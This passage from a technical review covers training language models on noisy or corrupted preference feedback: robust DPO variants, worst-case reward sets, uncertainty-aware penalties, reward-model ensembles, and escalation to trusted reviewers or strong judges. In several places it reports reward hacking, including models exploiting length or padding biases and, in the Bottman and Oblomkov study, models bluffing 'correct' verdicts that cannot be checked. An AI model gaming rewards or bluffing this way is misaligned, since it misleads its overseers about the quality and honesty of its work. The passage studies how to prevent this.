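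Training starts with ordinary DPO and all weights at 1, then alternates between two steps. In the weight step, the algorithm divides each margin d by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, 1.48 times the median distance from the median. This gives z, which RW-DPO, unlike PLC-DPO, does not centre on the average. A negative z always means that the model prefers the other answer. The algorithm then computes the agreement g = tanh(z/2), which runs from −1 to 1, and the current charge v = max{0, λ + log(w)/a}. If g is zero or more, the new weight is 1. If g is negative, it is

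w = min{1, v(1 − g) / (2|g|(1 + v))}

In the model step, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and trains the language model on the weighted comparisons. The developer chooses a cutoff c and sets λ = e^c − 1. In the first weight step, only comparisons with z below −c lose weight.

In the bleach and vinegar example, a careless click recorded the cheerful answer B as better than the warning A. If the model has learned from other comparisons to favour such warnings, this label might have z = −3 and g = −0.905. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, λ is 1.72 and a is 0.70. The first charge v is 1.72, which gives a new weight of 0.67. If the margin stays the same, the charge falls to 1.14 and the next weight is 0.56, followed by 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24. Because 0.24 is below the saturation weight, the charge is now zero and the seventh update sets w to 0, which changes the comparison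 to "A over B". A label with z = −0.5 would have kept its full weight throughout.

For the language model, Luo and colleagues used a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, and these settings rule out full reversal. The same label's weight then goes to 0.60, then 0.58, and settles at 0.57, which still removes nearly all of the label's influence. If the measured spread is 1, so that d is also −3, the label's pull is 0.95 under ordinary DPO, 0.015 at a weight of 0.57 and −0.05 after full reversal. Full reversal adds little because the model already prefers the warning.

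### RW-DPO on a language model

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated answers. They flipped between 0% and 30% of the labels at random and ran each setting three times. A separate reward model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows average win rates after two passes through the data.

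| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO loses more with each step, and correcting for a single flip rate recovers only part of the loss, even when that rate is exactly right. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stay near 54% throughout. With 30% of the labels wrong, either method would have produced a model that the judge preferred to one trained by DPO on the original labels. This is the strongest result in favour of robust estimation, and neither method needs reviewers or extra data.

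It is less clear that the methods succeed by finding wrong labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30% to 31% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. In the runs with 30% flips, about 21% of all comparisons were therefore flipped but kept their full weight. DPO scored 41.7% at roughly that level of error, while RW-DPO scored 55.1%. The flips that RW-DPO down-weighted were probably the most harmful, since labels that differ most from a model's predictions affect training most, but this may not explain the whole difference.

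The results for PLC-DPO are even harder to explain by label correction. When Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections from the final model, flipped comparisons received no more correction than the rest. Cho and colleagues had found better separation in their own tests, where a flipped comparison had a 73% chance of getting a higher "reversed" share than an unflipped one when 20% of labels were flipped. The corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training, but Luo and colleagues could not check because PLC-DPO does not store them.

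Both methods also beat DPO on data without added flips, by 2.8 and 3.8 points, possibly because UltraFeedback already contains errors. Bukharin and colleagues concluded the same about their datasets when R3M beat DPO on unaltered data.

Another possible explanation is that these methods move the model further in the same training time. DPO on clean labels was still improving, with its win rate rising from 37.8% after one pass to 50% after two. RW-DPO, with a smaller cut, had reached 48.8% after one pass. Cho and colleagues tested a related explanation by rescaling the margins without correcting any labels, and the win rate was 51.2%, compared with 59.0% for their full method. A comparison with DPO trained for longer, or with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, would help settle the question.

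Accuracy on held-out clean comparisons also counts against the idea that the methods recover the true preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO predicted the correct label 65.3% of the time, RW-DPO 61.2% and PLC-DPO 61.0%. The models whose answers the judge preferred were worse at picking the better of two existing answers. The judge may have biases that happen to favor these methods, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also preferred PLC-DPO's answers to DPO's when Cho and colleagues used it as the judge on 280 prompts.

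The flat win rates also depend on a second pass through the data. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 48.8% without added flips to 31.6% with 30% added flips, and PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights come from the model's own margins, which are unreliable until training has sharpened them. A developer who makes only one pass would still get a better model than with DPO, but its win rate would fall as flips increased.

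RW-DPO identifies flipped labels much better when the margins are clear. In simulations where only easy comparisons had flipped labels, it flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. On the language model, between 24% and 50% of its flags were correct. Luo and colleagues tuned every method in the simulations on clean labels, which a developer with compromised feedback may not have.

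The theory behind RW-DPO, unlike R3M's, allows for a constant share of flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the method finds the right ranking and identifies the flips on all but the closest comparisons, where one label provides too little information. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of features and that true margins grow with the dataset. It also assumes that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction, which errors tied to features of the answers can prevent. The proof doesn't cover the settings used for the language model, because they reduce the weight of suspected flips without reversing them.

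### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A developer can also accept that the data fit several reward functions and train a model that does reasonably well under all of them. Mandal and colleagues begin with the fit described earlier, which uses the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that agree best with it. They then keep every reward function whose average log-likelihood on the data is within ζ of the best fit's. The main part of this allowance is

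ζ ≈ 6εH√k

where H is the number of steps in a task and k the number of features that determine the reward. From this set Θ of plausible reward functions, they look for the policy π, meaning the rule by which the model acts, that solves

max over π of min over θ in Θ of [V(π, θ) − V(π₀, θ)]

Here V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π under reward function θ, and π₀ is a reference policy, such as the model before training. The formula subtracts the reference policy's reward because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

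Suppose two reward functions fit the data almost equally well, but one of them overrates long answers. A policy that writes long answers gains 6 points over the reference policy under that function and loses 4 under the other. A policy that writes short, accurate answers gains 3 points under the function that overrates length and 2 under the other. Training on the better-fitting function could select the long answers. The worst-case rule selects the short ones because their lowest gain is 2, compared with −4 for the long ones. Using this rule doesn't require establishing which function is right.

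This approach has the broadest guarantee of those discussed here. The guarantee holds against the attacker described earlier, who can alter answers as well as labels, whereas rDPO's covers only random label flips. The theory assumes that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features, and Mandal and colleagues tested the approach only in a simulated grid world. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* applies the worst-case idea to language models. Its method trains the language model to match a reward model's scores, and a cautious version maximises the smallest improvement across a family of reward models consistent with the labels.

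It is hard to decide how large the set of plausible rewards should be. If it is too large, a developer has no reason to train on the feedback. In a one-step task with 100 features, for example, an ε of 1.2% makes ζ about 0.72. A reward function that scores all answers equally predicts every label with probability one half, so its average log-likelihood is at most log 2, or 0.69, below the best fit's. This gap is smaller than ζ, so the set includes that function. Under it, no policy can improve on the reference, so the best gain the method can guarantee is zero, which the developer can also get by leaving the model unchanged. Constants in proofs are often larger than practice requires, so a developer could choose a narrower set, but it would protect against less corruption.

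## The case for holding back when the reward is uncertain

A developer can also estimate how far to trust each score or label, and leave the model unchanged where trust is low.

The argument for holding back is that training on an inflated score does more harm than skipping a good comparison. The model will probably learn what it missed from a similar comparison later. But if it trains on an answer whose score is too high, it writes more answers like that one, and reversing the change can take far longer than making it did.

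### Why a wrong step can cost more than a missed one

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for claims that nobody can check. A model asked whether a program has a bug can reply "correct", which earns a fixed reward without any check. It can also reply "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which earns a reward only if the input works. On a buggy program, "correct" is false but always earns the reward. Training with GRPO changes the model by an amount proportional to h(1 − h), where h is its chance of giving the honest verdict, because the model learns nothing from a group of identical verdicts. This factor is 0.25 when h is 50% and 0.0099 when h is 1%, so a model that has almost stopped giving honest verdicts learns from a corrected reward about 25 times more slowly than one that gives them half the time.

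The order of training also mattered. On logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward only for verdicts it could prove, then switched to a reward that also covered bluffs. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model was trained on the second reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps. On easier puzzles with a slightly better reward for honesty, honesty fell in all four runs but then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

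A second reason for caution is that scoring errors do not cancel in reinforcement learning as they do in an average of labels. The ideal solution weights answers by e^(r/β), where β is the penalty strength. At β = 1, overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by 2.72, and underrating it by one point multiplies it by 0.37. These average 1.54, so errors that average zero still inflate the weight. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average inflation is e^(σ²/(2β²)). This is equivalent to adding σ²/(2β) to the score, so ordinary training favours answers whose scores are unreliable.

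A weaker penalty makes this much worse. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap in true reward between training on a flawed reward and training on the true one grows exponentially with the size of the scoring errors and with 1/β.

### What a reward model does not know

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data could reduce it and aleatoric if not. Raters who compare two poems may split evenly no matter how many of them vote, and more votes only measure this aleatoric uncertainty more precisely. For a question about a rare drug interaction, the uncertainty may be epistemic, because the reward model may have learned from only three similar comparisons and thirty more could settle which answer is better.

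Holding back makes sense when the reward is uncertain because evidence is missing, since the developer can wait for better evidence. When raters split evenly between two poems that are about equally good, the split is the correct training signal, and discarding the pair keeps the model from learning it. A standard reward model outputs one number per answer, so equal scores could mean either a real tie or a guess.

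The most common way to estimate the removable kind of uncertainty is to use an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting values. The mean of their outputs serves as the score, and the spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. The members tend to agree only where the data determine the answer. Developers often use five members, which gives only a rough estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error of the estimated variance at 71% with five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members.

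A Bayesian last layer is cheaper. The developer keeps the network fixed and treats only the weights θ of its final layer as uncertain. If z is the list of features that the network computes for an answer, then in the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, the score and its uncertainty are

r = θᵀz, u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + cI

The sum runs over all comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers. The weight w is discussed below, and cI is a small constant term. H measures how often raters have compared answers that differ in each feature. Having a hundred times as many comparisons on a feature cuts the uncertainty about its effect by a factor of about ten.

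Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves each term of H unchanged, so at a given w, H is the same whichever answer the rater chose. If hurried raters pick the longer answer in 400 comparisons, their labels reduce the reward model's estimated uncertainty about length as much as 400 careful labels would. An ensemble trained on those labels has the same problem, because every member learns to favour length and their scores agree. Both methods mainly measure how much relevant feedback there was, and give little indication of whether it was right.

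The uncertainty estimates themselves need testing. *RewardUQ* compares four estimation methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters and finds that none is best in every case. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models were more overconfident.

### Three ways to use the estimate

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 2.6, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. Ordinary training favours B. A cautious developer has three options.

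| Response | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract one standard deviation | A: 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8; B: 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6 | Training favours A |
| Shrink the update | A: 1.0 × 0.96 = 0.96; B: 1.6 × 0.50 = 0.80 | Training favours both, A slightly more |
| Skip the pair | B has a 72% chance of being better, below a threshold of 75% | No training on this pair |

**Subtracting.** The table subtracts one standard deviation, but a developer could choose any multiple. Hahami and colleagues derive a specific amount by imagining an adversary who makes the reward worse but pays a price, set by β, for departing from what the reward model believes. The resulting pessimistic reward is

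−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

For a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the rule's score is μ − σ²/2β, which removes exactly the bonus that ordinary training gives to unreliable scores. At β = 0.5 the rule scores A at 1.96 and B at 1.60, so training favours A. At β = 1 the scores are 1.98 and 2.10, so training favours B again. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model, so there is less need for pessimism about the reward.

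This expression approaches the members' mean as β grows and their lowest score as β shrinks to zero, so two common ensemble rules are its limiting cases. The short formula, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, can subtract too much when the members' scores form separate clusters. If eight of ten members score an answer 3 and two score it 0, then at β = 0.25 the short formula gives −0.8, lower than any member's score, while the full expression gives 0.4. Hahami and colleagues also show that a standard Bayesian treatment leads to the opposite rule, μ + σ²/2β. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify subtraction, which is justified because training selects for overrated answers.

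**Shrinking.** Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, leave the score alone and reduce the update. Their method, UARM, estimates how much of the variation in a group's scores is real (the signal) and how much is measurement noise. It then multiplies each answer's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that answer)

The figures in the table are for a group with a mean score of 1.0 and a signal variance of 1. The model still learns from B, but at half strength.

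Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good, short answer scores 8, and a padded answer full of buzzwords gets a spurious 20. The padded answer raises the group mean to 9, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer −0.15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the padded answer and 1 for the others, UARM reduces the padded answer's advantage to +0.20. The good answer's advantage is still negative, at −0.33, because UARM subtracts the ordinary group mean. Without the padded answer, the mean is 5.3, so giving that answer little weight in the mean would have put the good answer above average.

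In tests on three datasets, UARM identified the more reliable scores. On UltraFeedback, an ordinary reward model had a mean squared error of 1.48 on a random half of the items, compared with 0.38 on the half that UARM rated most certain. On HelpSteer, another dataset of rated answers, the figures were 0.61 and 0.39. These tests used existing answers, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of training a language model with UARM to later work. They also warn that UARM's intervals may become unreliable as training moves the model away from the data used to calibrate them.

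### When to skip an item

Skipping needs a threshold. Suppose that training on a right label is worth 1, training on a wrong one costs λ, and skipping is worth 0. If the label has probability q of being right, training on it is worth q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

For λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, for λ = 3 it is 0.75, and for λ = 9 it is 0.9.

In the example, B leads A by 0.6 points. If the two scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 1.0²) = 1.02, which gives B a 72% chance of being better. If a developer thinks a wrong label does three times as much harm as a right one does good (λ = 3), a label needs at least a 75% chance of being right, so the developer should skip the one that favours B. At λ = 2 the threshold is 67%, and the developer should use the label. Nobody knows the true λ for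 a given pipeline, but it is larger where mistakes are harder to reverse.

The rule discards useful comparisons even when feedback is good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, honest raters pick the better answer with probability σ(d), which exceeds the threshold only when the preference margin d is greater than log λ. At λ = 3, a developer who had honest raters and knew every margin exactly would still discard all pairs with margins below 1.1. The remaining pairs are easier to judge, and each gives the reward model less information. In the formula for H, the weight w is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 at a margin of 3, so one comparison between equally good answers carries as much information as five or six at that margin.

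Skipping can also distort the labels that remain. When the reward margin between two answers is 2, about 12% of honest raters prefer the weaker one. The rule gives their labels a low probability of being correct, so it discards them and keeps the other 88%. The remaining labels all favor the stronger answer, and training on them widens the margin well beyond 2. A developer can prevent this distortion by deciding whether to use a pair before looking at its label, though most of the pairs kept will still be easy ones.

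A strict threshold can discard a lot of good material. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a language model stop partway through an olympiad mathematics problem when its estimated chance of success fell too low. When the model abandoned 90% of attempts, accuracy on the answers it completed rose from 43% to 91%, but the number of correct answers per 100 attempts fell from 43 to about 9. A training pipeline with a similarly strict filter would keep only a small amount of very clean feedback.

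If a right label on a hard item is worth v instead of 1, the threshold becomes λ/(v + λ), which is 0.6 for λ = 3 and v = 2. At that threshold, the developer would train on the label favouring B. A developer can also apply the rule only to removable uncertainty, which keeps honest disagreement between raters in the data. Another option is to send the item to a reviewer instead of discarding it.

If a developer skips doubtful training items, the model still answers every question it gets, whereas a model taught to say "I don't know" declines some of them. The arithmetic is similar, though: Davidov and colleagues assign a fixed reward to stopping, and the model stops when the expected reward for continuing is lower. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on school mathematics, one model answered 70% of its training problems correctly. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the simple version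 of their theory predicts that this model will keep answering when "I don't know" earns less than 0.7 and may stop answering altogether when it earns more.

Bad feedback can also distort this kind of training. If a checker rejected 30% of that model's correct answers, the average reward for an attempt would fall to 0.49. A reward of 0.6 for "I don't know", which was safe with an accurate checker, could then teach the model to give up on problems it can solve.

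### What reward model ensembles achieved

The first large tests of pessimism in language-model training date from 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained five smaller reward models on the same set of its preferences, using different random seeds, and in one condition they flipped 25% of the labels. When they used these models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the true score above a single model's by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell as they chose from more answers using the ensemble's mean score, but not when they used its lowest score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean.

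In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced the problem, but removing it also required a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With pessimism, a penalty of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back useful learning. The test conditions favoured ensembles in one respect, because the wrong labels were random flips and gave the five members no common bias to learn.

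Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for errors shared by the members of a reward model ensemble. They pre-trained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size. These models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles whose members came from different pre-training runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models.

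Training still exploited mistakes shared by all five members of the ensemble. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too wordy when it measured overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved more generally that if members' errors average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. A bias common to all members remains, however large the ensemble.

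Suppose each reward model in an ensemble overrates long answers by 0.8 points and adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 models cuts the standard deviation of the random error to 0.1 but doesn't reduce the 0.8-point bias. Disagreement between the models reflects only their random errors, so a penalty based on it would lower the scores of long and short answers alike.

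Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three small scoring heads reached about the same true reward as three full reward models. Given the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, however, heads that share a network probably make more of the same mistakes than separate models do. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead lowers the reward for answers whose features are unusual compared with those of answers from the model before reinforcement learning. This can catch a strange new exploit that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but it gives little protection against a bias that already affects ordinary answers.

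### Discounting rewards in simulated worlds

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined the two kinds of uncertainty in one rule. The method, UARD, divides an action's estimated value μ by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here σₘ is the disagreement among five value estimates, and σₕ is the disagreement among three simulated human raters. The developer sets the constants λ, α and β (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above). In the main tests, λ was 2, and α and β were both 0.5.

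Singha tested the rule on grids where an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points while avoiding trap squares that gave 4 points but were harmful. Over the last 100 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average and the UARD agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. On a smaller grid, a standard agent visited the trap 16.2 times, and agents that estimated both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them still visited it 13.5 times. Discounting reduced this to 9 visits when based on the raters' disagreement alone, 4 when based on the value estimates' disagreement alone, and about zero when based on both.

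The agent achieved little besides avoiding traps. Its mean reward on the 10 × 10 grid was 1.23, versus 165.87 for the standard agent, and Singha attributes the difference to the traps it avoided. But agents lost 0.1 points per step and episodes lasted at most 80 steps, so an agent that avoided every trap and always reached the goal would have averaged at least 2 points. On the smaller grid, UARD raised the true return from −19.8 to −4.0, the same return an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return there, but the listed returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

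Dividing the reward also makes the ranking depend on where zero is set, which subtraction does not. With the standard deviations of answers A and B as σₘ and no disagreement among raters, UARD gives A 2.0/1.2 = 1.67 and B 2.6/2 = 1.30, so A wins. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so subtracting 3 from both original scores should change nothing. But A then gets −1.0/1.2 = −0.83 and B gets −0.4/2 = −0.20, so B wins. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so greater uncertainty makes an answer look better. A developer who applied UARD to a language model's reward would need to choose the zero point carefully.

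UARD also tolerated noisy ratings. As Singha raised the noise in the simulated ratings from zero to 30%, safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for standard agents and from 0.3 to 0.4 for UARD. However, Singha designed the simulated raters to disagree most about the traps. One rater's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement marked the places where the reward was false. If real raters all mistake length for quality, they will agree about long answers, and UARD would barely discount those rewards.

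## The case for sending doubtful items to trusted reviewers

Robust losses and uncertainty penalties do little against a bias that every rater shares, such as mistaking length for quality. A doctor who rejects one long, wrong answer adds information the dataset lacked.

The main argument for escalation is that trusted reviewers can add reliable information, whereas robust estimation and abstention only change how a developer uses the feedback already collected. When that feedback fits two explanations equally well, the developer can't tell which is right without new information. Escalation also keeps the hard comparisons that an abstention rule would discard.

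### When the data fit two explanations

Suppose 100 raters compare answers to medical questions. Fifty always prefer the more accurate answer, and the other fifty always prefer the more reassuring one. Ranking answers by accuracy fits half the raters' labels and ranking them by reassurance fits the other half's, so the labels alone cannot determine which ranking is right. Collecting another million labels from the same people would not help. A doctor could settle the question by judging a single pair in which the more accurate answer is the less reassuring one.

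Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe a general version of this problem. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' scores but shuffle the items, so that a bad item gets the scores a good one should. Both groups then produce the same pattern of ratings, and the developer can tell them apart only by rating some items personally.

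### How a few checked items can rescue a bad dataset

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified model to study how much a few checks can achieve. A developer has n data points, of which an unknown share α come from the true distribution. The rest can be anything, including points that an adversary chose after seeing the good ones. The developer also has k verified points from the true distribution.

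Even when most of the data are bad, the untrusted data can narrow the candidate answers to a short list. Bad points that resemble the good ones do little harm, and bad points that look very different form their own clusters. If a fraction α of the data are good, at most 1/α separate clusters can be as large as the good one, so there are at most five when 20% of the data are good. The verified points then show which candidate is right, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

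In the general theorem, each data point i has a convex (bowl-shaped) loss fᵢ(w), which measures how badly the parameters w fit it. The parameters lie within a distance r of the origin, and S measures how widely the gradients of the good points' losses spread around their average. From the untrusted data alone, the algorithm finds a small ellipse containing some w for which

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ O(S·r/√α)

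Here f̄ is the average loss over the true distribution, w* is the best choice of parameters, and O omits a constant factor. With d parameters, the squared half-widths of the ellipse add up to about r²/α, compared with d·r² for the original search region. For 10,000 parameters and α = 10%, the first sum is a thousandth of the second, ignoring constants.

The verified points are needed only to find a good w inside this ellipse. Charikar and colleagues prove that one verified point can be enough. Their proof assumes that the loss depends on a weighted sum of the point's features and changes no faster than that sum, and that extreme feature values are rare.

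The theorem does not give a useful guarantee for reward models. A Bradley-Terry model whose scores are weighted sums of features is a logistic classifier, and Charikar and colleagues call their bound essentially vacuous for such classifiers. Scoring all answers equally gives a loss of only 0.69, while the bound allows an excess loss of about 1/√α, which is never below 1. The theorem also requires convex losses, and those of neural networks are not convex. It gives a reason why a few checks might be very valuable for reward models, but does not prove that they are.

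Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how many items a manager must rate personally in a crowdsourcing project. There are n raters and n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the manager wants the best share β of them. At least αn raters are reliable, which means that their errors are independent and that they put clearly better items higher, though they may be harsher or more lenient than the manager. With 99% probability, the method finds βn items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible (ε is an accuracy here, not a corruption rate). Up to constants, this requires

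ratings per rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

Neither number depends on n. A manager who wants the best tenth of the items to within 0.1 must rate about 1,000, multiplied by a logarithm and a constant, whether there are ten million items or ten billion. That workload is close to the minimum when good raters are scarce. The raters' workload is much less practical: if half of them are reliable, by the same formula each rater must provide about 800,000 ratings, although Steinhardt and colleagues expect this number can be reduced.

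The method groups raters according to the items they rank highly. Reliable raters broadly agree, so they form one large group. The manager's ratings of random items show which large group to believe. The manager rates last, so dishonest raters cannot adapt their ratings to the manager's.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, showed that far fewer good raters can be enough. In their model, each rater gives a yes-or-no verdict on r random items, and good raters err independently with probability p. Checking a fixed number of items, however large the collection, then recovers nearly all the true values if

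α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

With ten verdicts per rater, one good rater in 1,023 is enough if good raters never err, and about one in 350 if they err 10% of the time. At the threshold, the bad raters can make every pattern of verdicts equally common, which leaves no information in the dataset. To see why so few checks are needed, suppose the ratings establish that any two items are either both good or both bad. Then the items are either all good or all bad, and checking one decides which. But the method needs about n^r raters, where n is the number of items and r is the number of verdicts per rater. For 1,000 items, that is a million raters with two verdicts each, or 10³⁰ with ten.

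All these results require some raters to be good. If every rater has the same length bias, α is zero, and the checked items are no more useful than they would be alone.

### A router that calls a stronger judge

Developers can also escalate doubtful items during training, with a strong AI model as the trusted reviewer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a router that sends only some comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, because calling it for every comparison would make training too slow. The router works in five steps.

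1. A pairwise reward model reads the prompt and two answers together and estimates the difference in quality between them. Models that score answers separately would be less suitable, because they could disagree about the scores while agreeing on every comparison.
2. The router computes an uncertainty u, which is larger for comparisons unlike those in the training data.
3. If u is below a threshold, the router keeps the reward model's estimate.
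4. If u is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair. The router turns its verdict into a large positive or negative difference, or zero for a tie.
5. Each answer's advantage is its average difference from the other answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning uses these advantages to update the language model.

The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where φ is the list of features that the network computes for the comparison, λ is a constant, and Σ is built in much the same way as H⁻¹ in the Bayesian last layer. The reward model also divides its estimate by u, which shrinks estimates for unfamiliar comparisons. Because Σ measures missing evidence and not close calls, the router avoids spending calls on pairs that careful raters would split over, where a stronger judge could add little.

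Suppose the reward model scores answer A above B, C and D by 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1 points, so A's advantage is the average, 0.8. If the comparison with D is uncertain and the judge prefers D with an assigned confidence of 99%, the difference between A and D becomes −4.6 and A's advantage falls to −1.1. This single verdict reverses the direction of training for A, which helps if the judge is right and does harm if it is wrong.

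Xu, Lu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 comparisons and tested the router on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench, two sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. For each threshold, they also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
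| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Having the judge decide every pair, rather than none, raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, the router achieved most of that gain with fewer than half the calls.

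The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so routing by uncertainty takes more time than random routing for the same number of calls. It still scored higher on RewardBench when both took about the same time, with 90.6% in 540 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random routing.

The gains were smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. The table shows the results with the most calls, on three tests of how well a model answers open-ended questions.

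| Feedback | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |
| Uncertainty routing | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |

The highest score on every test came from routing by uncertainty, but the margins were small. With about 6% of pairs sent to the judge, random routing did slightly better on MT-Bench, at 7.71 against 7.65. Random routing with 6% or 9% of pairs scored lower on Arena-Hard than using no judge. More accurate verdicts should not make a model worse, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

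### Teaching a cheap judge from expert feedback

The router asks the strong judge again whenever a similar comparison comes up. If the expert's time is very scarce, a developer may prefer to train a cheap judge on the expert's verdicts and let it do most of the grading. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks that no automatic checker can grade. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both tasks, the cheap judge was a copy of the model in training.

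In one version, the expert's feedback changes only the cheap judge's instructions. The expert grades some of the model's current answers, and a strong model writes a rubric from ten of these graded answers. For the stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics and combined the three whose grades agreed best with the expert's. The expert then graded 100 new answers after every 50 steps of training against this judge. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, training stopped until the judge had a new rubric. Stopping promptly mattered because Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse.

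In the other version, the developers fine-tuned the cheap judge on the expert's written feedback. This judge was harder to exploit, so they updated it every few hundred steps without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

The table shows what share of the attainable improvement each method achieved. The attainable improvement is what the model gained when the expert graded every answer, which was 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for experiment plans.

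| Cheap judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smaller budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

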